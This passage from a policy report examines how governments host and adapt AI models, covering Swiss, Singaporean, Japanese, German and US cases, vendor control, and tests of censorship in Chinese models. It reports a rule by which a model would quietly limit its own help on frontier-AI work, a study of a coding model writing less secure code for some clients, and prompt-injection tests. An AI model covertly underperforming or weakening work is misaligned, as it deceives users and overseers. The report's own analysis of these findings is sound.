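Few government offices have chosen Apertus so far, largely because of its quality. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy told Ibrahim that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Liip felt that the model wasn't ready and so had not used it in any client project, but it found version 1.5 more useful and better at following instructions. Apertus gives Swiss administrations a fallback if foreign developers stop publishing weights, but a public model makes civil servants independent of other developers only if their offices choose it.

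### SEA-LION and the limits of adaptation

AI Singapore, a national programme at the National University of Singapore, built SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) to handle Burmese, Tamil, Thai and other languages that the large developers neglect. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues introduced it to researchers in *SEA-LION* (2025). It is more a body of training data and methods than a single model, and AI Singapore applies these to one set of weights after another.

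Version 3.5 came in two forms, built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma 2, as *OpenSeal* (2026) notes in a review of the region's models. In late 2025 AI Singapore released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen. The newest, version 4.8 of September 2026, uses Nemotron 3 from the American chip company NVIDIA. Another version uses the Swiss model Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that the programme chose it because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data a model learned from. Singapore has thus worked with American, Chinese and Swiss weights within about two years, so it seems unlikely that any one of those developers could force it to accept their terms.

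Version 4.8 is an example of how AI Singapore can change the weights it takes over. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the team started with continued pre-training, which means giving a finished model more of the same kind of training on new text. The team trained the smaller model, with 30 billion weights, on 150 billion tokens, a hundredth of the amount used for Apertus. This took less than five days on 32 chips. Training the larger model, with 120 billion weights, on 33.5 billion tokens took about eight days, and even a small state can afford training runs of this size.

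The text included instructions in five Southeast Asian languages, translations between those languages and English, and material on mathematics, science and programming to preserve skills from NVIDIA's training. On SEA-HELM, a set of tests that AI Singapore designed with native speakers, the larger model's overall score rose from 49.3 to 63.4. It gained most in the languages where it had been weakest, rising from 21.8 to 56.4 in Tamil and from 5.0 to 31.4 in Burmese. The smaller model gained less, and on the test of Thai cultural knowledge it did worse than both NVIDIA models in the comparison.

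Post-training relied heavily on NVIDIA's models. AI Singapore fine-tuned on its own collection of examples, but its main method was distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights. The student writes an answer, and at each token the training compares the student's probabilities for the possible next tokens with the teacher's. The training aims to reduce the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over those tokens, where *p* is the student's probability for a token and *q* is the teacher's. The sum is zero when the two models agree and grows when the student gives high probability to tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely. Afterwards, the team merged each resulting model with a finished NVIDIA model of the same size.

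AI Singapore wanted to improve language skills, and a strong teacher model from the same family suits that purpose. But the method also pulls the student model towards the habits of its NVIDIA teacher, including how it handles political questions. A government that wanted a model to reflect its own constitution would need to train it differently, and could not assume that a model with a regional name held the region's values.

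Some of the base developer's choices also survive because they would be expensive to change. AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. It produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did. A Tamil document therefore takes up far more of the model's context window (the text it can consider at once) and costs more to process. *SEA-LION-v4.8* treats this as a limit that more training data cannot fully overcome.

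AI Singapore lets anyone download these models. It is unclear whether Singapore's own ministries rely on them, and its officials may well use something else, as most Swiss officials do.

### Japan's Gennai, with foreign and domestic models side by side

Japan's Digital Agency, which runs shared computing for the ministries, has built a platform called Gennai. It includes a chat assistant and a range of applications for government work, and it runs on several models. About 100,000 officials had access by 29 May 2026, and the agency plans to extend access to about 180,000. The trial runs until March 2027, and full use should follow in the next fiscal year, according to AiSeek's *Government AI ‘Gennai’ launches large-scale pilot for about 180,000 officials* (2026).

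eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* reported that the models on offer in July 2026 included Amazon's Nova Lite and several from Anthropic. These are proprietary, and Japan wants its own companies' models alongside them. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* gives three aims: to promote safe use of domestic AI, to improve it through feedback from government work, and to create steady demand for it. Two of these aims are industrial policy, but the agency also wants models that suit Japanese vocabulary and cultural values.

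Japan's government was due to test three domestic models between September and November 2026: tsuzumi 2 from NTT Data, Takane 32B from Fujitsu and PLaMo 2.0 Prime from Preferred Networks. They run on SAKURA Cloud, the only Japanese service approved for the government's shared cloud. Officials at the Digital Agency and several ministries compare unlabeled answers from different models, shown in random order, and pick the one they prefer. The agency will use the results when deciding what to buy for the following fiscal year.

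A blind test is a fair way to find out whether officials like a Japanese model as much as an American one, but it is much less useful for assessing loyalty. An official comparing two summaries of a trade dispute will probably choose the clearer one, and she can't tell from them whether both have left out the same awkward fact. A slant that appears in one answer out of fifty would hardly affect the result.

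A model can count as Japanese even if a foreign company trained its original weights. The Digital Agency's instructions (2026) required companies applying to supply Gennai to state whether they had developed their model from scratch or from another language model, and the agency evidently accepts both. One of the seven suppliers it selected in March 2026 offered Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B, according to CodeNote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*. The "Llama" in the name means that Meta, an American company, trained the original weights. By contrast, Preferred Networks says it developed PLaMo Translate, another model for Gennai, entirely in Japan without relying on foreign models.

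A domestic model needn't be open either. NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks sell theirs as commercial products, so the Digital Agency is in much the same position towards them as DINUM is towards Mistral. But it has more suppliers to choose from and asks them more questions. Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan government AI trial puts vendor know-how safeguards in focus*, reports that a model's development history and the legality of its training data are becoming part of procurement. This gives the state some information about what it is buying, though it has to trust the vendor's account.

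In the agency's first user survey, about 72 per cent of respondents were satisfied with Gennai, and the estimated time saved averaged 1.83 hours a week, according to AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026). But 31 per cent used it rarely or not at all, so fewer officials depend on it than have access to it.

On 30 October the agency added a trial application that searches past answers and reference material, then drafts replies to questions in parliament for officials. News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads* reported the agency's assurance that officials will finalise the answers and that it will not delegate judgement to AI. But a tired official may not change much in the draft. For this task, the choice between a Japanese and an American model probably matters less than who selects the past answers the application can search.

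### Foreign weights on German machines

German federal bodies have relied more on self-hosting. *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung* (Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of the federal administration's own language-model projects, conducted for the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. The survey found that the projects mainly used open models from outside Europe and ran them on the administration's own hardware. Staff either could replace a model with low to medium effort or already had several suitable models to choose from, and no outside company was essential to running or developing the applications.

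The study judged the risk of blackmail to be small, partly because the tools only supported staff, who could carry on working if a tool failed. This is good evidence that no foreign developer could shut the German systems down. Being able to switch models also offers some protection against unwanted behaviour, since an administrator who finds that one model avoids a subject can try another model. But someone has to notice the problem first, and models from different developers may have the same gaps.

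Wachsmann and colleagues consider replaceability insufficient and recommend that the German government examine, and if appropriate pursue, its own openly available model, one that reflects European norms and values. Germany would then be following Switzerland's approach and would face the same difficulty of persuading offices to use the model.

A government that owns its machines can still depend on foreign suppliers. In 2025, a software development pilot built on KIPITZ, the AI portal of Germany's federal IT centre (ITZBund), combined the portal with NVIDIA's commercial AI software, according to Materna's *AI initiative for the federal government* (2025). NVIDIA can't use such a product to change how a German assistant answers a question about pensions, but the administration depends on the company for updates.

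*Nachnutzung generativer KI-Systeme* (Tiemann and Wachsmann, 2026) compares seven German government systems for generative AI as they stood in October 2025. Two were federal, KIPITZ and the foreign ministry's PLAIN. The others belonged to Hamburg, North Rhine-Westphalia, Baden-Württemberg, Hesse and the city of Munich. The systems did similar jobs with similar open-source components, but Tiemann and Wachsmann thought a single platform for everyone was unrealistic because the projects were already well advanced and served different users. They recommended common standards instead, so that one government could plug another's components into its own system.

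They also distinguish two ways of sharing. In *Mitnutzung*, or shared use, one body runs the system and others connect to it as separate customers. In *Nachnutzung*, or reuse, a government takes the software and runs its own copy. A state that connects to someone else's service depends on that operator for the model and usually for the standing instructions, while a state that runs its own copy can change both.

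France is moving towards a single operator with the power to make its tools compulsory. Germany's arrangement wastes some money on duplicate work, but officials in Munich and Hamburg use assistants run by different administrators, so a political slant in one assistant would not automatically spread to the other.

### Who does what in each system

The table shows the situation in late 2026. Governments rarely publish system prompts, so most entries in the system prompt column are inferences from who runs each system.

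| System | Who pre-trained | Who post-trained | Who hosts | Who writes the system prompt | Officials using it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus in Ticino | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | The same institutions, then Artificialy | The canton | The canton or Artificialy | About 100 in the first test phase; current number unknown | In service |
| SEA-LION 4.8 | NVIDIA, continued by AI Singapore | AI Singapore, with an NVIDIA model as teacher | Whoever downloads it | Whoever runs it | Unknown | Available to download; use in ministries unclear |
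| Gennai, foreign models | Amazon and Anthropic | Amazon and Anthropic | Government cloud, probably through a foreign provider | Digital Agency, within the vendors' rules | About 100,000 had access in May, not all of them active | Large-scale trial; 180,000 officials planned |
| Gennai, domestic models on SAKURA Cloud | The Japanese vendors, or the suppliers of their starting weights | The Japanese vendors | SAKURA internet | Digital Agency | Unknown; staff of the agency and several ministries | Blind tests scheduled for September to November; purchases undecided |
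| German federal systems | Mostly developers outside Europe | Mostly the same developers | Mostly the federal administration | The body that runs each system | Unknown | In service |

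## What self-hosting takes away from the vendor

A company that hosts a government's assistant can cut off access, change the model, read or record requests, filter answers, enforce a usage policy and raise the price. Most of these powers depend on the company operating the machines, so it loses them when an administration runs a fixed copy of the weights itself, as many German federal bodies do. The vendor can then no longer exploit or abandon its customer, but it also can't stop that customer from misusing the model.

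### Cutting off access

Each request to a hosted service carries a credential that identifies the customer. If the vendor cancels the credential, the assistant stops working within minutes.

A vendor may have no choice about cutting off access. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It disabled both models for every customer the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported, and the company argued that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Its older models kept working. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers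 got Fable back the next day.

Losing one product for less than three weeks is bearable, but Europeans were alarmed by how easily it had happened. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the cut-off a significant step towards making such actions normal. Modern Ghana reported that French presidential candidates across the political spectrum were calling for more independence from the United States in AI.

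A model on a ministry's own machines would have kept working, because its requests never reach the vendor. But no ministry could have hosted Fable, since Anthropic doesn't publish the weights. Self-hosting protects a government from losing a model it already has, but doesn't entitle it to the next one. The US government could also restrict exports of the replacement chips that a self-hosting ministry will eventually need.

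### Changing the model without notice

Besides swapping the weights behind a product name, a hosting vendor can add hidden instructions or send some requests to a different model.

Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* describes a rule under which Fable 5 would recognise requests about developing leading language models and limit its own effectiveness without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed the rule in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. After an outcry, it apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Few ministries develop leading language models, so the rule would hardly have affected them. But a vendor could apply the same method to any subject, and a customer who saw only a mediocre answer would have trouble telling a deliberate restriction from an ordinary mistake.

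A government with its own copy of a model can check whether the weights have changed. A standard program uses the weights file to calculate a fingerprint, a short string of characters that comes out different if even one weight has changed. An auditor can record the fingerprint when the ministry approves the model and compare it with a new one a year later. If the two match, nobody has altered the weights. The assistant may still behave differently, because the administrator can change the system prompt, the documents or the software around the model. The fingerprint also can't show whether the weights were sound in the first place.

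A fixed copy also keeps its faults. If researchers find that a model misreads a common type of legal clause, a hosting vendor can quickly correct it for all its users. A self-hosting ministry has to hear about the problem, then find a replacement or retrain the model.

### Reading requests and filtering answers

A vendor's machines normally have to process a request in readable form, so the vendor could read it even if the contract forbids this. Some vendors insist on keeping the text. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable to study and stop attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and conceded that the policy had real downsides with customers. A month of questions from foreign ministry officials could easily reveal the ministry's position in a negotiation. With self-hosting, the vendor sees none of this, and only the administrator has logs.

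Vendors also filter requests or answers with a separate program, called a classifier, which blocks those that appear to belong to a forbidden category. When Fable returned, Anthropic had added a classifier that stopped the bypass technique behind the dispute in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. The service told users when it had blocked a request and passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic later retrained its biology classifier to block harmless work less often. A public health agency that used Fable would have found its assistant more helpful after that change, but it would have had no say in either the original restriction or the retraining.

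These classifiers run alongside the model on the vendor's machines, so they aren't included when someone downloads the model's weights. Some developers publish their own classifiers, which an administrator can install, adjust or leave out.

### Usage policies, licences and prices

To enforce a usage policy, a vendor needs a rule the customer has accepted, a way to notice violations, and a sanction. Self-hosting removes the last two, but the rule may survive in the licence, the legal terms under which the developer publishes the weights.

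The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Apertus and many of Alibaba's Qwen models, places no limits on what a model may be used for. Meta's licence for Llama 2 incorporates a policy that forbids military use, among other things. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and they must then delete the model.

Meta has no practical means of making anyone comply with the Llama licence. According to a 2025 article on ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, it emerged in autumn 2024 that the Chinese military had built a model on Llama 2, and Meta called this use unauthorised. Meta's objection did not get the weights back. A licence binds a government more firmly if the developer can sue in that country's courts, but the developer first has to find out how a ministry is using a model that runs on government machines.

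Self-hosting also limits a vendor's control over prices. When Fable came back, customers could spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits, Search Engine Journal reported. The US government has obtained deep discounts from several AI companies, and a later agreement offered agencies Meta's Llama models at no cost, according to FedScoop. A vendor can withdraw a discount on a hosted service once thousands of officials depend on it, but Meta can't start charging for copies of Llama that agencies have already downloaded. The agencies still have to pay for computers and staff to run the models.

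### A proprietary model on a sovereign cloud

Arrangements like France's contract with Mistral limit foreign governments' influence, but how much power the vendor keeps depends on who operates the model.

If the vendor's staff run the model on the sovereign cloud, they can still change versions and adjust filters much as they would on their own machines. If the vendor delivers a copy for the state to run, the model stays the same until the administrator installs an update. The licence still applies, however, and the vendor can build its end date into the software, which may check for a valid licence key at startup and stop working once the key has expired. The vendor can therefore still cut off access, but only when the contract ends, on a date the state knows in advance.

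Dependence on updates is harder to escape. If the vendor stops supplying new versions, the model keeps running, but security flaws remain and officials start to prefer the better tools they have at home. A government that isn't allowed to repair the model itself, or pay another company to do it, has a weaker bargaining position when the contract comes up for renewal.

A government can bargain for some protection in advance. It might obtain the right to keep running the last version after the contract ends, or have a third party hold a copy of the weights and release it if the vendor goes bankrupt. These terms are worth more if the government secures them before a million officials rely on the assistant.

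A domestic vendor is subject to the government that buys from it. Anthropic obeyed the US government within hours, and a French company would have to obey a lawful order from the French government. Buying from a domestic vendor protects the state from foreign pressure, but it also makes the vendor a weaker check on the state.

### Llama 2 at the US personnel office

That check matters if the people running the model might misuse it. The best-known case so far of officials using a self-hosted model for politically sensitive work comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US federal government's human resources agency.

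New leaders arrived at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) on 20 January 2025. Four days later the agency could email the entire federal workforce, a much faster launch than usual for a new OPM system, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025). On 28 January OPM used the system to send a message titled "Fork in the Road", which invited employees to accept deferred resignation by replying with just the word "resign".

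WIRED later reported that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had used Llama 2 to analyse the replies. Ukrainska Pravda's *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters* summarises the story. The model ran locally and sent no data over the internet. Musk's own company offered its model, Grok, only as a closed service at the time, so DOGE could not have downloaded it.

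The team presumably wanted to separate acceptances from questions, refusals and insults. A search for the word "resign" would have done much of that sorting. Llama 2, released in July 2023, was already an old model, and its smaller versions can run on a single good workstation.

Official documents are consistent with this account but don't confirm it. OPM's *Privacy Impact Assessment for Government-Wide Email System (GWES)* (2025) disclosed that employees "programmatically evaluate responses" and that the agency might use the replies in personnel decisions. The inspector general's auditors found that one specialist's workstation ran the scripts that sent the emails and analysed the answers. Neither document mentions Llama or any other AI model. There is also no public evidence of how often the model misread a reply, or whether anyone's job depended on its output.

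Even less is certain about the next round of emails. From 22 February, OPM asked federal workers each week to list five things they had accomplished. Baio's *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees’s responses* cites an NBC News report of a plan to have a language model judge from the answers whether each person's job was critical, and says Musk denied it. Many employees believed that Llama 2 was processing their replies, but WIRED could not confirm it.

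Because Meta had published the weights, DOGE staff did not need an account with the company or its approval. Meta would not have seen their requests, and it would have had no service to suspend if it had objected. The licence probably allowed the work anyway, since it forbids discrimination and unlawful conduct in employment but does not forbid counting resignations.

OPM's internal checks were weak as well. Two review boards that normally assess new systems never examined the email system, and only the chief information officer and the acting director approved it. OPM replied that the boards' advice was non-binding, that the chief information officer made the final decision, and that most employers would consider it routine to email all their staff. During the audit, OPM officials interrupted both demonstrations of the system, and the agency missed the deadline for all eight of the auditors'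 information requests. When the chief information officer closed the system in August 2025, he also authorised staff to dispose of its copies of the records, in line with federal archive rules.

If an outside company had hosted the model, it might have held a second set of logs beyond the agency's reach. But the case is weak evidence that a vendor would have prevented anything, because almost any AI company would have agreed to sort replies to an email. It is better evidence that a small team with an old model and one workstation can apply AI to the correspondence of a whole civil service without having to tell any outsider.

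### How good a check vendors are

Self-hosting may take little oversight away from vendors, because they are poor at policing governments anyway. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* makes this point about military, intelligence and police work in particular. Much of that work is secret, and contracts often require the vendor to retain no data, so it can't later check what an agency did with its model.

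Classifiers still work under such contracts, because they can block a request without storing it. But they detect recognisable dangers such as malicious code. A request to sort a list of employees by what they wrote in an email looks like ordinary office work, and whether it is an abuse depends on what a manager does with the list. To notice a purge, a vendor would need to see much of an agency's work over some time, which governments that care about sovereignty want to prevent. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would make the company better able to detect abuse, but would also increase the risk to state secrets.

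A vendor can also refuse to sell, or insist on terms that the government dislikes. Forethought notes that the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department brought autonomous weapons and surveillance to the attention of Congress. This would have been much less likely if the military had been running a downloaded model. But the government responded by excluding Anthropic from its contracts, so a vendor's refusal constrains a government only until it finds a more willing supplier or hosts a model itself.

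Self-hosting therefore removes the most restraint where the vendor knew how officials used its model and was prepared to lose the contract over misuse. Few vendors meet both conditions. With other vendors, the most dependable restraint was probably the model's own training, which works without logs or staff monitoring.

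## What the original developer leaves in the weights

A government that downloads a model also inherits the results of its training. India was an early example. It had banned several Chinese apps over data security, but soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the government announced that it would allow Indian servers to host DeepSeek, according to the China Media Project (2025). Local hosting keeps Indian users' questions out of China, but it doesn't change the weights. The China Media Project found that even versions of R1 that outside developers had labelled "uncensored" repeated the official claim that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times".

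### How a developer's choices get into the weights

A model learns facts and opinions by the same process. If its pre-training text contains twenty articles praising a policy for every one that criticises it, the model becomes more likely to praise the policy than to criticise it, even if nobody at the company cares about the policy. The developer chooses which websites, books and languages to include and what to filter out, and each choice shifts these probabilities a little.

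States can also affect the training text by publishing a lot of it. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* study of Chinese media material in CulturaX, an open collection of training text. The researchers found that several GPT and Claude models could reproduce distinctive phrases from media coordinated by the Chinese state, at rates of 3 to nearly 10 per cent. American models can therefore pick up this material even though no American developer set out to spread it.

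Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the link between text and behaviour more directly in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They chose three models with published training data (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) and used other language models to classify samples of the English documents. For each of eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, they calculated the score (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of documents supporting a position and *O* the number opposing it. The score is 1 if every document with a view supports the position and −1 if every one opposes it.

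They then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice tools, which match voters with parties. Wording can change a model's answer, so they varied it and collected 2,160 answers to each statement. The models' stances closely followed those in the training text, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the base models, which have had no post-training, already showed this pattern. Each dataset had between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

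A correlation over eight issues and a few small models can't prove that the training text caused the models' stances, and the classifiers made mistakes. But models learn by predicting text, so it would be odd if the text had no such effect. Ceron and colleagues also found that separately collected pre-training datasets contained very similar stances. A ministry that dislikes one model's lean on welfare may therefore find much the same lean in the next. Being able to switch models is thus less protection against an unwanted lean than against a developer withdrawing its product.

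The developer's intentions matter more in post-training, when staff choose the example answers and decide what to reward. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The result is therefore not a neutral model with a safety filter on top, and an administrator who dislikes the developer's political examples cannot remove their influence by deleting a separate file.

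The law in the developer's country influences both stages. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. Companies must also file their algorithms with the internet regulator. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no provision in them on publishing weights. Chinese law may therefore not require DeepSeek to censor weights that it gives to foreigners. But the company also runs a chatbot for the Chinese public, and using the same weights for both is presumably easier than making a less censored model for export, which would cost money and might attract official attention.

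### Filters that stay on the company's servers

DeepSeek doesn't rely on the weights alone to censor answers on its website. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied five Chinese chatbot services in March 2025, including those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. They entered 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, ran each five times, and examined the traffic between the browser and each company's servers.

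The services had separate software that blocked some questions before the model could answer. Other filters acted on the web searches or the answer itself. Sometimes the service sent a nearly complete answer to the user's computer, then replaced it with an error message. Ablove and colleagues argue that companies need such filters because training is too unreliable to satisfy strict legal controls.

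None of this software comes with the weights, so a ministry's own copy of DeepSeek will answer some questions that the website blocks. Tests of the website are therefore a poor guide to how the ministry's copy will respond. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, avoided this problem with GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that tests through a company's own service may give different results.

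### What remains in DeepSeek R1

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of censorship in the weights themselves. Its aim was to separate "local censorship", which is specific to one developer's model, from refusals that almost all models share, such as refusing to help with a weapon. An earlier set of questions about China was little use for this because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 per cent of them.

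The researchers drew 96 categories of people, events and themes from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They discarded any question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, asked R1 the rest, and kept those it censored. About 10,030 English questions remained.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these questions it skipped that step. It gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3 per cent of cases and openly refused in 2.7 per cent. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it stated the Chinese government's position. An official who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but she may not realise that a confident answer has left out what she asked for.

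The researchers included only questions that R1 censored in this collection. To find out how common the censorship was, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each category. R1 censored every question in 66 of the 96 categories and more than 90 per cent of the questions in 86 of them. The lowest rate was 67 per cent, for questions about the Great Leap Forward. The categories cover subjects that Chinese censors are known to care about, so we can't infer from these rates how often R1 would censor a ministry's everyday questions.

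The researchers also used the original collection to compare languages and models:

| Model | Language of the questions | Share censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1 | Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1 | Korean | 81.3% |
| R1 | Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 13.4% |
| Six small models trained on R1's answers | English | 0.15% to 0.30% |

The selection favours high rates for R1 in English, so the small difference between English and Chinese means little. But the drop in Farsi suggests that the training covered some languages much more thoroughly than others. An administration that tests a model only in English could misjudge how it behaves in the language its officials use.

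DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored far fewer of the questions. DeepSeek probably added much of R1's censorship in later training, although the selection of questions exaggerates the difference.

The models in the last row of the table matter to any office with modest hardware. DeepSeek made them by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples from R1. Although their names include "DeepSeek-R1", they have almost none of R1's censorship, apparently because few of the examples were censored answers. Albergotti (2026) describes a similar case in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, in which a DeepSeek model stated that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it described "internment-type facilities".

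A model's ancestry is therefore an uncertain guide to its behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that companies can adapt and rename Chinese models and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. The report describes each of these products as carrying the original training and behaviour. That is a reasonable expectation when a company has lightly modified the original weights, but less so when a different model has only learned from the original's answers. In either case, a government needs to know where a model came from, if only to decide which tests to run.

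### The US government's tests

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on performance, cost, security and politics. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

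The absolute figures were fairly low. In one dataset, 5 per cent of DeepSeek V3.1's English responses and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones matched misleading Party talking points, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. These figures don't necessarily conflict with those in *R1dacted*, because the two tests measured different things. *R1dacted* counted refusals and stock responses on subjects chosen for their sensitivity. CAISI checked for particular official claims, and a response that avoids the subject may make none of them.

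CAISI also ran the test on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It used a larger set of questions, so the scores can't be compared with those from September. The score is the average share of Party talking points that the model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, an updated version of R1 that was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7 per cent in English and showed very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic.

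CAISI's main 2026 evaluations do not cover political content. Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost (CAISI, 2026), and its July assessment of GLM-5.2 adds security and safeguards against misuse. The joint British and American test of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 covers only hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). CAISI's best evidence on political content is therefore still its December 2025 figures for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model Moonshot has since replaced.

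A former State Department official complained in Just Security that American testing of Chinese models had been slow and sporadic. CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, he wrote, but the results then sat inside the government for months. CAISI also answers to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said when it published the DeepSeek results that they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This political oversight doesn't make the measurements wrong, but a European government choosing between Chinese and American models would want a second opinion.

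The security results have improved more clearly. An assistant that reads incoming mail may receive a message with hidden instructions, and a badly trained model may follow those instead of the official's. In 2025 CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey such instructions. In the July 2026 tests, none of 31 publicly known attacks took over GLM-5.2, although it resisted attacks that CAISI developed itself less well than closed American models did. This resistance also comes from the developer's training, so a ministry that hosts the model itself gets whatever resistance the developer provided.

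### How newer models answer political questions

Private testers have covered more recent models. In October 2026 the American evaluation company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China, in five forms of language. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's latest model still refused often. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused and tended to endorse official positions instead, though they sometimes criticised China. Asked whether the country violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and described the evidence as extensive.

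Chinese models leaned further towards official positions when the question was in Chinese. They generally leaned less when told in the system prompt that they were running in the United States, and they also leaned less when Ozerov ran them inside software for coding agents. A ministry may therefore see more or less slant than in these tests, depending on its language and system prompt.

Other tests found heavier censorship. In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. The models gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 per cent of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

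A company called Interpretic AI tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese, using questions from an academic study in *PNAS Nexus*. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that an unnamed language model judged 98 of 113 answers on sensitive subjects (87 per cent) to be censored. Interpretic publishes a modified Qwen with the censorship removed, so it has an interest in a high figure. The *PNAS Nexus* study, which has no such conflict of interest, found that Chinese models refused more of the questions than models from elsewhere and gave shorter and less accurate answers. The differences between Chinese and foreign models were larger than those between answers to questions in Chinese and in English.

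Censorship varies among Chinese models and persists in newer ones. The newer models seem to vary more than R1 did, and one that will discuss human rights abuses may still give the official line on Taiwan. Either habit could matter to a foreign ministry, but an office that drafts parking rules could use the same model for years without encountering either.

### Does the influence reach ordinary office work?

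Most civil servants use their assistant for letters, summaries and sometimes code, and never ask it about Tiananmen Square. Political views inherited from the original developer would therefore be a much bigger problem if they affected those routine tasks.

Ozerov gave the models some tasks that touched on politics only indirectly. Some models inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, and so did OpenAI's newest image model. A wrong name on a map or in a list of countries is a small error that a careful official would correct, but it could embarrass a government that published it. Avoiding Chinese models would not have prevented the error, since an American product made it too.

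*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* describes a test by Hirundo, a company that evaluates and repairs open-weight models. The company asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B to write the same small web service many times, with registration, login and storage for private text. Hirundo changed only the sentence in the system prompt that named the client, then ran standard attacks on each finished program.

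At least one attack succeeded against 70 per cent of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59 per cent of those written for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a pro-democracy group in Hong Kong exposed every user's private text to anyone with an account, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client. When the prompt also asked for secure code, attacks succeeded against 74 per cent of the American contractor's programs and 59 per cent of the neutral client's. According to Hirundo's own statistical tests, none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance.

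If the effect is real and general, it is a strong reason for a defence ministry not to tell such a model whom it is working for. But the evidence is weak so far. Hirundo tested one fairly small model on one task, chosen because it showed the clearest gap of the eleven tried, and choosing that way tends to exaggerate the typical gap. Hirundo also offers a repaired version of the model. At the start of November, nobody outside the company appeared to have repeated the experiment.

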